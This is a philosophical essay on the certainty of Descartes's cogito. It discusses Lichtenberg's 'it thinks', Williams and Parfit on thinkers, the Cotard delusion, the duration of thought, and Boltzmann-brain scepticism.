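In a letter of 1640, Descartes distinguishes conviction, where some reason remains that might lead us to doubt, from knowledge, which rests on a reason so strong that no stronger one can ever shake it. A belief could therefore be infallible, well grounded and impossible to doubt now, and still fall short of knowledge in this strict sense if a reason for doubting it might turn up later.

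### Does an atheist know that he is thinking?

The defective-nature doubt looks like a reason of that kind. In the Third Meditation Descartes says that he cannot be completely certain of anything else until he knows whether God exists and whether God can be a deceiver. The critics in the Second Objections concluded from this that in the Second Meditation he did not yet know that he was a thinking thing. They also thought the requirement was plainly wrong, since an atheist is clearly aware that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.

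Descartes answered that he had been speaking only of conclusions that we remember without having the reasoning in mind. He said that "I am a thinking thing" is a first principle, and that logicians do not usually call the awareness of first principles "knowledge". An atheist may be clearly aware of the truth about triangles, but this is not true knowledge, because he cannot be certain that he is not mistaken about what seems most evident to him. The Sixth Objections returned to the atheist, who now insisted that not even an all-powerful God could deceive him about triangles, and Descartes repeated his point about a less powerful maker.

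Descartes's answer may mean that the cogito does not need God because it is a first principle, or that the cogito is safe only while I attend to it, like anything else I see clearly. The Latin slightly favours the second reading. Descartes allows the atheist *cognitio*, something like awareness, but denies him *scientia*, knowledge in the strict sense. Newman observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Descartes uses *cognitio* when he calls the cogito his first item of knowledge.

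On Newman's reading, I can doubt everything, including the cogito, but only in the way Paul describes, after my attention has moved on. I can then suspect in general that whatever seems most evident to me is false, and this includes the cogito even though I am not thinking of it. Suppose I find a note in my own handwriting that says "Today I discovered something absolutely certain", and I cannot remember what it was. I can still wonder whether it was true. The Third Meditation supports Newman, because Descartes lists his own existence with "two and three make five" among the things that convince him completely whenever he turns to them. So does the Fifth, where he says that the certainty of all other things depends on the knowledge of God, and makes no exception for his own existence.

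Other commentators hold that the doubt does not extend to the cogito. They too can cite the Third Meditation, where Descartes also says that whatever the "natural light" of reason shows him, such as that his existence follows from his doubting, cannot be open to doubt in any way. Gueroult, in *Descartes' Philosophy*, explains why arithmetic might be less secure than the cogito. I have to think the cogito to doubt it, so doubting it is enough to make it true. Mathematical truths, by contrast, might be conditions only of how I represent things, not of the things themselves.

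The American philosopher Janet Broughton built a full account of the *Meditations* on this idea, which Newman (2004), in *Rocking the Foundations of Cartesian Knowledge*, sets out and criticizes. On her account, certain truths are immune to doubt because nobody could use the method of doubt unless they were true. For "I exist", the argument runs:

1. If I use some consideration to doubt whether I exist, I must grant that I am doubting something.
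2. If I am doubting something, then I exist.
3. So if I use some consideration to doubt whether I exist, I must grant that "I exist" is true.

Broughton calls such truths "indubitable", meaning that they cannot be false while I am doubting them, not that people are unable to doubt them. This is similar to infallibility, but with doubting in place of believing. Her list includes "I am doubting", "I seem to see a light" and "something cannot come from nothing", but not "two and three make five".

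If she is right, Descartes escapes the objection known as the Cartesian circle. He seems to prove that God exists from premises he perceives clearly, and then to trust his clear perceptions because God exists. If those premises were already beyond doubt, the argument would not be circular, and an atheist could know for certain that he himself existed.

Newman objects that Broughton's argument establishes only a conditional. It is just as sound with a unicorn in place of "I", because if a unicorn is doubting something, the unicorn exists. A sceptic who is not sure that he is doubting therefore learns nothing about himself. Newman adds that the meditator, unlike the unicorn, really is doubting and can see that he is, but Broughton cannot appeal to this, since she wants the argument to work for someone who is not yet certain of his own thinking. He also asks what makes the steps themselves certain.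 If each step needs another argument of the same kind, the arguments never end, and if the steps rest on clear perception, the argument is circular again.

The unicorn objection seems right, and it also limits the argument from seeming. I can prove that nobody falsely believes he is thinking without establishing that I am thinking. For that, I have to notice that I am thinking. Newman thinks Descartes started from this certainty about his own thinking, and he cites the reply to Gassendi, where Descartes says so.

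If Newman is right that the doubt can return whenever my attention wanders, it can return even after I have proved that God is no deceiver, and I will have to begin again. Newman and Nelson proposed in 1999 that God's existence eventually becomes self-evident to someone who meditates on it enough, so that trying to doubt it defeats itself, just as trying to doubt one's own existence does. But if this makes the truth about God permanently safe from doubt, it is hard to see why "I exist", which was already self-defeating to doubt, was not safe from the start.

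Newman might answer that the truth about God does more than "I exist", because it includes God's not letting me go wrong about what I perceive clearly. It therefore removes the general suspicion, while "I exist" implies nothing about my other beliefs. This explains why I might need God in order to trust arithmetic. A badly made mind could find it just as evident that two and three make six as I find it that they make five. But any mind that believes it is thinking is right, however badly it is made. The defect could at most spoil its grasp of *why* it is right, since it has to follow the argument with the same unreliable faculties.

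Newman therefore seems to have the better case about Descartes's vocabulary, since Descartes reserves *scientia* for what no later doubt can disturb and repeatedly says that it requires knowledge of God. But the other side has the better case about the doubt itself. An atheist who asks whether he is thinking can answer as well as Descartes can. He has no reply to the vague suspicion that something he once found certain may be false, but in this one case the suspicion disappears as soon as he remembers that the thing was "I am thinking" and thinks it again.

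## Is there a thinker, or only thinking?

The argument from seeming shows that nobody can believe falsely that he is thinking. But it begins with someone who is being deceived, and so assumes that the thinking belongs to somebody. Some critics object that Descartes can be sure only that thinking is going on, not that there is an "I" doing it.

### "It thinks"

The German physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg (1742–1799) writes in a late entry of his notebooks, known in English as the *Waste Books*, that we know only that our sensations, representations and thoughts exist. "It thinks, we should say, just as one says, it lightnings." He adds that to translate *cogito* as "I think" is already to say too much, and that we assume the "I" out of "practical necessity".

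In "it is lightning", the "it" does not refer to anything and is there only because the verb needs a subject. If "I" is in "I think" for the same reason, my existence does not follow from my thinking. Lichtenberg did not want people to stop saying "I", but we can need an assumption without knowing that it is true. He was attacking the doctrine of a soul that underlies our thoughts and survives the body. In his view, the self was only a series of connected thoughts and representations.

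Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, thinks Lichtenberg's remark means that we are often passive when thoughts come to us, not that thoughts might occur without anyone having them. On that reading, the remark is no objection to Descartes, who never claimed that we actively produce all our thoughts.

Friedrich Nietzsche also starts from the way thoughts arrive. In section 17 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he writes that a thought comes when "it" wants to, not when "I" want it to. He thinks even "it thinks" assumes too much, because the "it" is already an interpretation of what happens. He suspects that people are reasoning from grammar: thinking is an activity, every activity has someone who performs it, so there must be a thinker. In section 16 he lists other assumptions behind "I think", including that thinking is the effect of some cause and that I already know what thinking is, since otherwise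 I could not tell whether what is happening in me is thinking or, say, willing or feeling.

This last worry does little harm to Descartes, who counts willing and feeling as kinds of thinking. It also matters little that thoughts come unbidden, since a headache does too and is still mine. Nietzsche is right that the grammar of a verb cannot show that an event needs someone to perform it, but this only removes a bad reason for believing in a thinker. Thinking might still need a thinker, as sneezing needs someone to sneeze, even though a flash of lightning needs no one to perform it.

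In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume reports that whenever he looks into what he calls himself, he finds only particular perceptions, such as heat, love or pain. He concludes that a person is a bundle of perceptions that follow one another very quickly. Hume could answer the objection that he must exist in order to find anything by saying instead that there was a search and then a perception of heat. A better objection is that the self may not be the kind of thing that would appear among his perceptions, just as a photographer may not appear in any of the photographs she took. In an appendix of 1740, Hume admits that he cannot explain what unites the perceptions of a single mind.

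Immanuel Kant made this unity central in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He held that it must be possible for "I think" to accompany all my representations, his general word for perceptions, ideas and the like. I can hear a melody, for instance, only if I am conscious of the earlier notes together with the later ones. But Kant thought this unity was purely formal. In the chapter on the Paralogisms, a set of fallacious arguments about the soul, he accuses philosophers of mistaking it for knowledge of an object. I am always the subject of my thoughts, but it does not follow that I am a substance. The "I" is a simple idea, but it may stand for something complex, just as a city can have a one-word name. And even if I seem to myself to be the same throughout my life, no one thing may have lasted all that time. Kant imagines a series of substances, each passing its states and its awareness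 of them to the next, as one elastic ball passes its motion to another. The last in the series would take all the earlier states for its own.

Bertrand Russell wrote in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945) that Descartes should have started from "there are thoughts", since the word "I" is grammatically convenient but does not describe anything we are given. He had been more careful in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). There he says that when he looks at his table, it is immediately certain that a brown colour is being seen. He accepts that this involves something or somebody that sees the colour, but not the more or less permanent person we call "I".

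Russell's earlier version does not refute the cogito if "I" means only whatever is doing the seeing. Descartes seems to use "I" this way in the Second Meditation. Kant's criticism applies to the *Discourse*, where Descartes moves directly from the cogito to calling himself a substance. Lichtenberg's remark threatens the cogito itself only if thinking can occur without belonging to anything.

### Whose thought is it?

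The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1978 that the impersonal way of talking breaks down once there is more than one thought to report. Take two reports of the kind Lichtenberg recommends:

1. It is thought: the shop is shut.
2. It is thought: it is raining.

If there is a thought that the shop is shut and a thought that it is raining, it does not follow that anything has the thought that the shop is shut *and* it is raining. A woman in Leeds may have had the first thought and a man in Lima the second, without anyone putting them together. An impersonal language therefore has to allow that thoughts can be separate from each other.

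This becomes a problem when thoughts are about other thoughts or doubts. Consider two more reports:

3. It is thought: it is not doubted whether it is raining.
4. It is doubted whether it is raining.

If the doubt is the man's and the thought is the woman's, report 4 should not make her thought false, since she was not denying that people in Lima have doubts. But nothing in report 3 limits her thought to her own case. We could try adding "here", to get "it is thought: it is not doubted *here* whether it is raining". But thoughts without thinkers have no locations, so this "here" is only a figure of speech, and Williams argues that no word could set the limit better than "I".

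Lichtenberg could accept this and say "it is thought: I am thinking", which puts the "I" inside the thought without saying that anyone has it. Williams replies that this is not enough. "It is raining here" and "it is not raining here" seem to contradict each other until we know where each was said. In the same way, we have to say where each thought belongs, in our own report and outside the thought. The natural way to do this is to name a thinker, as in "*A* thinks: I am not doubting whether it is raining".

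Williams conceded that the last step might go too far, because something less than a thinker might be enough to keep the thoughts apart. But it would have to be something beyond thought itself, which he believed was a problem for Descartes too. If I rely only on the point of view of consciousness, I can conceive of a thought happening only by conceiving of thinking it, and I cannot conceive of one that happens elsewhere. So I cannot get from that point of view to either Descartes's fact, that *A* is thinking, or Lichtenberg's apparently more modest fact, that a thought is occurring.

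*Descartes' Flash of Insight* defends Descartes against this diagnosis. It emphasizes that the meditator struggles against a deceiver and asks whether he might himself be the author of his thoughts, and concludes that he has the means to conceive of himself as one thing in an objective world. But a dreamer can also struggle against an opponent who is not there, so the struggle shows at most that Descartes can distinguish between himself and something else. The article argues more convincingly that connecting two thoughts and deducing a third requires a single "I" that has them all. This is Williams's point about the shop and the rain, applied to reasoning.

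Williams seems right that a world of many thoughts needs something to sort them. His argument has less force against someone who says only "there is this thought", because a single thought does not need to be kept apart from others. This leaves very little to be certain of, but Lichtenberg may have wanted no more than that.

### Lives without separate selves

The British philosopher Derek Parfit took up the possibility that Williams had left open. In *How We Are Not What We Believe*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he suggests that we assign thoughts to lives. We could say "in the life that now depends directly on body *A*, it is thought that it is raining", or identify the life as the one that contains this very thought. The thought in Leeds and the doubt in Lima then belong to different lives, so they no longer conflict, even though we have not mentioned a thinker.

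This would be circular if a life could only be defined as everything that happens to one person. Parfit therefore defines it by the connections between experiences, such as memory. He cannot use ordinary memory, because I can only remember experiences that *I* had, so he introduces quasi-memory. I quasi-remember an experience if I seem to remember it, it occurred, and it caused my apparent memory in the right kind of way, no matter who had it. In his example, Jane has some of Paul's memories. She vividly seems to remember hearing a tune, but she cannot tell whether she or Paul heard it. A life consists of experiences joined by many overlapping connections, including quasi-memory and the connection between an intention and the act that carries it out.

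Parfit accepts that people exist, and that "I think, therefore I am" is true, because we do ascribe thoughts to thinkers. He denies that a thinker exists separately from a brain, a body and a series of physical and mental events, and he does not believe that experience could reveal such a thing. He imagines thinking "Snow is falling" on Earth just before a machine creates an exact replica of him on Mars. The replica wakes, seems to remember having just had this thought, and adds "So it must be cold". The replica wrongly believes that one thinker had both thoughts.

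Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, withdrew his earlier claim that we could describe reality fully without saying that people exist, because Quassim Cassam had shown him that we could not. The content of my thought "I am cold" depends partly on whom it is about, so a full description of the thought has to mention me. Parfit did not believe that this helped defenders of a separate self. A full description of the thought "That is my audio system" has to mention the audio system, even though the system is only some components working together.

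Parfit was answering John McDowell, who doubted that we can conceive of thinking as "a subjectless occurrence, like a state of the weather". He imagined beings like us who have the concept of a body, and of the thoughts and acts connected with each body, but no concept of a person. They believe that experiences occur, but not that anyone has them. Parfit was inclined to think that their way of seeing themselves is no worse than ours. Even if he is right, it does not follow that none of them is thinking. We could visit them and truly say that they were, just as we can truly say that people with no concept of a nation live in one.

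A meditator who doubts that he has a body cannot use the label "the life that depends on body *A*", and he cannot trust his memories. But he can still refer to whatever life contains this thought. If "I" refers to whoever has that life, he can conclude that he exists, though he will be no closer to knowing that he is an immaterial substance.

### One thinker or several?

In 2012, Christopher Peacocke and John Campbell debated what a person who notices a thought is entitled to judge. In "Descartes Defended", Peacocke divides the cogito into an episode of conscious thinking, the judgment "I am thinking" and the conclusion "I exist". The judgment cannot rest on a premise about what I am doing, since that premise would already contain the "I", so Peacocke takes it to rest directly on the thinking. He argues that part of having the concept of thinking is treating one's own conscious thinking as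 a conclusive reason to judge "I am thinking", and that the "I" in any thought refers to whoever produces that thought.

Campbell replied in "Lichtenberg and the Cogito" that someone who was open-minded about his own existence and noticed a conscious thought might conclude only "I am thinking, if there is any such person", or "There is thinking". Campbell does not doubt that we know we exist. He suggests that we may need this knowledge to have the concept "I" at all, in which case it cannot come from the cogito. O'Brien tried to answer this charge that the cogito begs the question.

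Merlo, in *A defence of Lichtenberg*, argues that the two both wrongly assume that anyone who has the concepts "I" and "thinking", and is aware of her own conscious thinking, is entitled to judge "I am thinking". Merlo tests this assumption on two imaginary communities. The monoselfists believe that each normal brain gives rise to one self, while the poliselfists believe that it gives rise to several, such as a sensitive self and a deliberative self, which think together. When a monoselfist notices some thinking, she judges "I am thinking". A poliselfist will say at most "We are thinking", because she believes that no single self produced the thought. Merlo stipulates that experience feels much the same in both communities, and that the poliselfists have so much evidence for their theory, misleading or not, that they would be irrational to ignore it.

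Defenders of the cogito might answer that the poliselfists lack the concept of thinking, or that they are entitled to judge "I am thinking" but their theory overrides the entitlement, as the word of better mathematicians can rationally shake my confidence in a sound proof. Merlo argues that both answers require the concept of thinking to include the idea that every thought has a single author. He thinks it does not, because we ordinarily say that a union believes the management is being unreasonable, or that a jury thinks the defendant innocent, even if some of the jurors disagree. He concludes that our justification for "I am thinking" depends on a further belief, that there is just one self here, and that we cannot establish this belief by looking inward or by analysing concepts.

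His objection also applies to the argument from seeming. If I am deceived, then I am certainly thinking, but perhaps there can be deception without any *one* who is deceived. It does not help to reply that if we exist, then I exist. Merlo imagines a court of three judges who jointly declare, "We declare the defendant guilty, but I disagree". We would have no idea who was disagreeing. Elizabeth Anscombe raised a similar doubt in 1975 when she asked how I know that "I" is not "ten thinkers thinking in unison".

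Merlo calls his defence conditional because it takes no side on whether we experience a self when we think. If we do experience our thoughts as belonging to one self, the poliselfists are overlooking evidence. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support Lichtenberg's "it thinks", because a poliselfist accepts that where there is thinking, something is thinking, and she believes in more thinkers than Descartes did. She may not even have to give up "I", since she could use it for all her selves together, as we use "the court" for the three judges. To prevent this, Merlo has to make her refuse on principle to speak of the selves as a single group, and few people who came to believe in several selves would be so strict.

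### Thoughts that seem to be someone else's

McGinn suggests in *The Cogito* that I may be certain that a thought exists without being certain that it is mine. A sceptic can ask how Descartes knows that the thoughts he is aware of do not belong to somebody else. If Descartes has no answer, the cogito proves, against Lichtenberg, that someone exists, but not that Descartes does.

Some people with schizophrenia report something like this, which psychiatrists call thought insertion. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who said that when she looked out of the window at her garden, the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind. She said that he treated her mind like a screen and flashed his thoughts on to it. She was claiming that thoughts in her own mind were his, not that she knew what he was thinking somewhere else.

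Many philosophers explain such reports by distinguishing between having a thought and producing it. On this account, the woman knows that the thought is occurring in her and denies only that she is its author. Descartes could easily accept this, since he had considered whether a God was putting his thoughts into him. Alternatively, the thought may not feel like hers in any sense. Billon (2014), in *Why are we certain that we exist?*, holds that our experiences normally have a "subjective character", a felt quality of being ours. Elsewhere, he explains thought insertion by an abnormality in this quality.

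Neither account provides a case against the cogito. The woman speaks of *her* mind, and she does not disown her belief that the thoughts are inserted, which is itself a thought. Her report does suggest that a person can be directly aware of a thought and still sincerely ask whose it is, so McGinn's question is worth asking. But to show that Descartes might be aware only of someone else's thoughts, we would need a patient whose thoughts really were someone else's, and a report that they seem so is not evidence that they are. Most people would say that the woman's thoughts about the garden were her own, whatever caused them. Even if she were aware of a thought that belonged to Andrews, her awareness would still be thinking in the wide sense, and it would be hers.

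### "I do not exist"

In 1882 the French physician Jules Cotard described a *délire des négations*, or delusion of denials (Gerrans 2023). Patients with what is now called the Cotard delusion may say that they have no stomach or heart, that they are dead, or that they do not exist. Billon cites a survey of a hundred cases in which 69 per cent denied their own existence. One woman called herself Madam Zero. Others avoid the word "I" and refer to themselves by name, or as "he", "she" or even "it".

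Severe depersonalization, in which people feel detached from themselves, can lead to similar doubts without the delusion. Billon, in *Basic Self-Awareness*, notes that these patients too are often reluctant to use the first person. One nineteenth-century patient lost the notion of his own existence but said he never forgot that this was an illusion. Billon also quotes a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who reasoned that he could not know whether he existed because nothing could prove that he was thinking.

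Billon uses these patients to investigate why the rest of us are so certain that we are thinking. The certainty may come from reasoning, since anyone who understands "I" and "think" can work out that "I am thinking" is true whenever someone thinks it. In that case, people who doubt that they are thinking should be reasoning badly or misunderstanding the words. Or it may come from how our thoughts feel, in particular that they feel like ours. In that case, people could come to doubt that they are thinking when their experience changed, even if they reasoned as well as before.

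Billon argues that the evidence points to abnormal feelings rather than faulty reasoning. Two studies of people with depersonalization found normal intelligence, and only a subtle weakness in attention and memory when a task overloaded their perception. Research on deluded patients in general has found that they jump to conclusions on little evidence, but no convincing sign that they are worse at logic. Some Cotard patients act on their belief by asking for burial. When doctors ask these patients for their reasons, they often say that certain feelings are missing. One said that his deliberations felt like "those of a public body or corporation", and that he used to say "we" instead of "I". His description resembles that of Merlo's poliselfists, though his experience was far from ordinary.

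If the patients can reason, they ought to be able to follow the cogito. On Billon's account, a patient may agree that "I am thinking" is true for anyone entitled to say "I", but doubt that he is entitled to say it. Some patients compare their own speech to that of a machine. When a weighing machine announces "I speak your weight", nobody takes it to be thinking about itself, and a patient may hear his own "I" in the same way.

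There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Much of it consists of brief remarks by very ill people, which clinicians wrote down, in some cases more than a century ago. The research on logic mostly involved patients with schizophrenia, not the Cotard delusion. Campbell has questioned whether a man who walks and talks while saying that he is dead can mean what other people mean by the word. Billon replies that some patients still say after recovering that they *were* dead, a claim they should take back if they had merely misused the word. That helps, though recovered patients might also keep describing a terrible time as they did while ill. Billon offers his account as the best explanation of the evidence so far, and allows that later findings might overturn it.

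If the reports are roughly accurate, a person can think, reason and understand the word "I" without being certain that he exists. The cogito, then, does not persuade everyone who can follow it, but this is no objection to its truth. By Augustine's argument, a patient who believes that he does not exist is mistaken. To refute Descartes, we would need someone who believed that he existed and was wrong.

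The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger sides with the patients. According to k-punk's summary in *From Descartes to Cotard*, he thinks the patient's "I don't exist" is true because the self is a process that misrepresents itself as a thing. If "I" stood for a thing of that kind, the patient would be right, and so would anyone else who said the same. But a nurse who hears him say it takes him to mean that there is nobody in the bed, which is false, rather than to be denying a theory of the self.

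Billon's account gives Lichtenberg some support. If I need a feeling, beyond awareness of a thought, to know that the thought is mine, then a patient who lacks the feeling and says only "there is thinking" may be saying all that his experience allows. These patients show that a person's own thoughts can lack this feeling, but a demon who wanted to fool me about my existence would have to produce it when the thoughts were nobody's. It is hard to see how he could, since a thought that feels like mine must feel that way to someone.

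## Does the certainty cover a train of thought, or only an instant?

A demon that cannot deceive me about whether I am thinking now may still deceive me about whether I was thinking a minute ago. Descartes accordingly claims that "I am, I exist" is certain only for as long as he is thinking. He adds that if he stopped thinking altogether, he might at that moment cease to exist.

### The time it takes to think

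Near the start of the Second Meditation, Descartes decides to believe that nothing his "lying memory" represents ever happened. This puts in doubt not only his childhood and yesterday's dinner but also the earlier steps of his own reasoning, because he reaches the cogito through a series of doubts and by the end has only his memory of the beginning. Even his first statement of the result, that if he persuaded himself of something then he existed, is in the past tense. A demon could have created him just before he made that statement, with a vivid impression of having persuaded himself.

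Shorter pieces of thinking raise the same difficulty. Saying "I think, therefore I am" takes about two seconds, and the speaker has finished saying "I think" before she reaches "I am". On Paul's reading, the thinker grasps the whole argument at once and does not have to remember the premise, but grasping it also takes time, however little. Descartes himself ends the Second Meditation by pausing to fix his discovery in his memory, which he had set aside at the beginning.

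Descartes could reply that he does not have to remember the cogito, because he can think it again whenever he likes. But each repetition makes him certain only for that occasion. In the Third Meditation he says that a lifetime divides into countless parts, none of which depends on the others, so the fact that he existed a little while ago does not imply that he exists now.

Descartes thought that the cogito could last longer than an instant. According to *Thinking through Lines with Descartes*, he told Burman in 1648 that thought is not instantaneous, because "all my acts take up time", and that he can continue the same thought for a while. Burman objected that this would make thought extended and divisible, like a body. Descartes answered that thought is divisible in its duration but not in its nature.

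The French philosopher Jean Wahl nevertheless held that only an instantaneous act of thinking can free the soul from doubt. *Thinking through Lines with Descartes* tries to keep both views by saying that the thinking takes time but the thinker grasps it in an instant. It compares the cogito to an anamorphic picture, which looks like a jumble until the viewer, walking past, reaches the one spot from which a face appears. This describes well how the cogito can strike a reader, but the difficulty remains, because noticing that one is thinking is also an act of thinking, and Descartes said that *all* his acts take time.

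In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre argued that nobody could doubt anything in a single instant. At most, a person could suspend judgment in an instant. People who doubt suspend judgment because the reasons they have found are not good enough, and they intend to hold off until something new turns up, so doubt involves both the past and the future. A woman wondering whether her brother lied to her and a baby who has never met him both lack the belief that he lied, but only the woman doubts him.

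Sartre seems right that doubting is more than having no opinion. "I am doubting" is less secure than "I am thinking", because it may be partly a claim about how I came to withhold judgment. A defender of Descartes can reply that apparent reasons are enough. If the demon created the woman a second ago with the impression of having weighed the evidence, she would still be withholding judgment for what seemed to her good reasons, and most people would probably call that doubting. Even if it isn't doubting, something still seems to her to be the case.

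### A world five minutes old

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, exactly as it was then, with a population that "remembered" a past that never happened. No event at one time logically guarantees an event at another, so nothing I could find now, such as a scar, a diary or a fossil, would refute the hypothesis. Russell did not take it seriously, calling it "logically tenable, but uninteresting", but he used it to argue that remembering consists entirely of what is in the mind now, which could be the same even if there had been no past.

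Suppose a mathematician remembers working on a proof all morning and is now writing the last line. If the world is five minutes old, she did almost none of that work, and the earlier pages in her handwriting came into existence with everything else. She is wrong to think that she discovered the proof. It may still be valid, since that does not depend on who wrote it or when, and she can check it again this afternoon.

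She may still be entitled to use the early steps. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that in a long proof, memory normally keeps earlier results available without adding a premise about the reasoner's past, such as "I remember proving this at ten o'clock". This is a plausible account of ordinary knowledge, but it does not give her the certainty Descartes wanted, because memory could supply a false result in the same way.

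The world might have begun even more recently than five minutes ago, in the middle of someone's saying "I think, therefore I am", just after the word "think". The speaker would then seem to remember a premise that nobody had ever thought. She would be right that she existed, but wrong that she had inferred it. Believing "I was thinking a moment ago" does not make it true, any more than believing "I am walking" does.

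### Brains that form by chance

Russell offered no reason to believe that the past is unreal. Some physicists worry that modern cosmology provides one in the Boltzmann brain, a conscious brain that forms by chance out of randomly moving matter, with memories of a life that nobody lived.

It takes its name from the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906), who explained heat as the random motion of particles. Boltzmann understood entropy as a measure of how many arrangements of the particles would look the same to us. Smoke spreads through a room because there are vastly more ways for it to be spread out than for it to sit in one corner. The second law of thermodynamics, on which the entropy of a closed system never decreases, is therefore only overwhelmingly probable. The smoke could gather in the corner again by chance. The probability of such a fluctuation shrinks exponentially with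 the drop in entropy, Δ*S*:

*P* ∝ e^(−Δ*S*)

Boltzmann suggested that everything we see might be a large random fluctuation in a universe that is otherwise lifeless and uniform. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington identified the flaw in 1931. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so a universe that produced observers in this way would usually surround them with as little order as possible. In 2004 the physicists Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo concluded that the most common observer would be something like a brain on its own, rather than a person on a planet.

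In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2017) explains how the problem came back. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small, constant energy. If so, matter will thin out until space is almost empty, but quantum theory implies that even this space has a temperature, of about 10⁻³³ electronvolts. If it lasts forever and fluctuates as a warm gas does, every kind of object will eventually form in it, including brains. This worry arises from the standard model of cosmology, so it does not need an exotic theory.

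Carroll estimates the numbers by assuming that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons. Dividing the energy in their mass by the energy of a typical particle at that temperature gives about 10⁶⁶, the number of particles of radiation that would have to go into making the brain. This is roughly the drop in entropy, so brains form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). He then compares two imaginary universes, each as large as the part of ours that we can observe:

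| | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10¹⁸ (about the present age of ours) | e^(10¹²²) |
| Ordinary observers | between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ | between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | e^(10¹²²) |

The lower figure for ordinary observers is roughly the number of people who have ever lived, and the higher one allows for enormous numbers of simulated people. The uncertainty makes no difference, since e^(10¹²²) has more than 10¹²¹ digits. It also hardly matters how much of its surroundings a brain needs. By Carroll's formula, an Earth-mass object would require an entropy drop of about 10⁹⁴, and the long-lived universe would still contain about e^(10¹²²) of them.

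A Boltzmann brain forms by chance, so its memories are not evidence of its past. A photograph of a birthday party is normally evidence that there was a party, but not if the photograph formed by chance. In the same way, a brain might form with memories of doubting its senses, then whether it was awake, then arithmetic, without ever having doubted anything. Its impression that a conclusion has just followed from a premise might also be an accident.

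Looking around does not settle whether one is a random fluctuation. Carroll imagines a scientist who argues that the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would vanish if it were only a fluctuation, waits a second, looks again and finds it still there. But in a universe full of fluctuations, nearly all the observers who seem to remember making this check are themselves fluctuations.

It is disputed whether our universe will produce such brains. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space settles into a quantum state that does not change, so nothing ever forms in it. He acknowledges that their argument depends on unresolved questions about quantum mechanics. Empty space might also decay into a different state before any brains could form.

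### Can I believe that I am a Boltzmann brain?

Carroll argues that a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains undermines itself. My only reason to think that I am a Boltzmann brain is some physics that I seem to have learned, but if I am one, I never learned any physics. Such theories, he says, "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". He calls them cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, and recommends giving them a probability of zero, or very nearly, before looking at any evidence. He rejects the simpler argument that these theories must be wrong because I am not a Boltzmann brain, since nearly everyone with exactly my experiences in such a universe would make the same argument and be mistaken.

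Carroll accepts that an unstable theory might be true. A detective who reads in her notes "all these notes are forged" cannot believe it on the strength of the notes, but they may still be forged. This makes his recommendation hard to defend, because he is also wary of settling facts about the cosmos by reasoning alone, and how long the universe will last is such a fact. He agrees, for example, that my being human should not count as strong evidence against a vast population of intelligent creatures on Jupiter. We can't do science without trusting our memories, which is a good reason to go on trusting them, but not a reason to think that the universe will be short-lived.

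The physicist Don Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning already rules them out. Bayesian reasoning favours the theory that made the evidence most likely. Boltzmann brains form at random, so the great majority should have jumbled experiences. If I were one, my orderly experiences would be an extraordinary coincidence.

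The American philosopher Adam Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, denies that there is any instability. He imagines swallowing a pill he thinks is aspirin, then reading on the bottle that it is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random labels. If he believes the label, he should not trust what he reads. If he does not believe it, he has no reason to distrust what he reads, so he should believe it. Neither position seems stable.

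Elga shows that what the person reading the label should conclude depends on what he thought likely beforehand. If he was sure that he would never see such a label without having taken the drug, he should conclude that he has taken it, and that his eyes are unreliable but happen to be right. If he thought that many strange explanations were about equally likely, such as another drug, a bottle labelled at random or failing eyesight, he should conclude that something strange is going on without settling on any one of them. And if Labelscramble makes people see random strings of a hundred characters, being able to read the label at all is strong evidence that he has not taken it.

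If most Boltzmann brains have jumbled experiences, they are like the last version of the drug, and Elga uses this comparison to set out Page's argument. Elga also considers the opposite case, in which my evidence is far more likely if I am a Boltzmann brain than on any other hypothesis. He finds this implausible, but says that I could then stably believe that I was a Boltzmann brain, because my reason would not depend on trusting my memory.

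The comparison is weaker at one point. In the pill case, I formed my background beliefs before I took the pill, when my eyes worked, but a Boltzmann brain had no such earlier time. Elga can answer that his starting probabilities are those that would be reasonable before any evidence, so I do not need a past to have them. But I still have to work out what follows from them, and a Boltzmann brain's sense of what follows formed as randomly as its memories did. This is the defective-nature doubt again, and a calculation cannot remove it because I would have to trust the calculation.

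Many versions of the argument assume that I should divide my confidence equally among all the observers who share my experiences. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, reject this assumption and argue that even strong evidence that I have countless Boltzmann duplicates is no evidence that I am one of them. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, defends it. He agrees that I should not believe I am a Boltzmann brain, but he thinks a skeptical problem remains. If the evidence for a universe full of them came to seem as strong as the evidence that there is more than one galaxy, I might have to suspect that something else, such as a hoax or an unusually realistic dream, had misled me about the science. He grants that the present evidence is too weak for this.

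None of these arguments undermines the belief that I am thinking. If I became convinced that I was a Boltzmann brain, I would lose my reasons for believing the cosmology that had convinced me. I would still have my reason for believing that I was thinking, because that reason does not come from anything I learned earlier, and the belief would be true even if I were a Boltzmann brain.

### Memory and the second law

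Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) argue in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* that human memory depends on the second law of thermodynamics, as records such as footprints do. Footprints on a beach are evidence that someone walked there, because smooth sand does not form footprints by chance. But our evidence for the second law consists of notes, books and recollections of past experiments, which we can trust only if the law holds. This circularity is much like the Cartesian circle.

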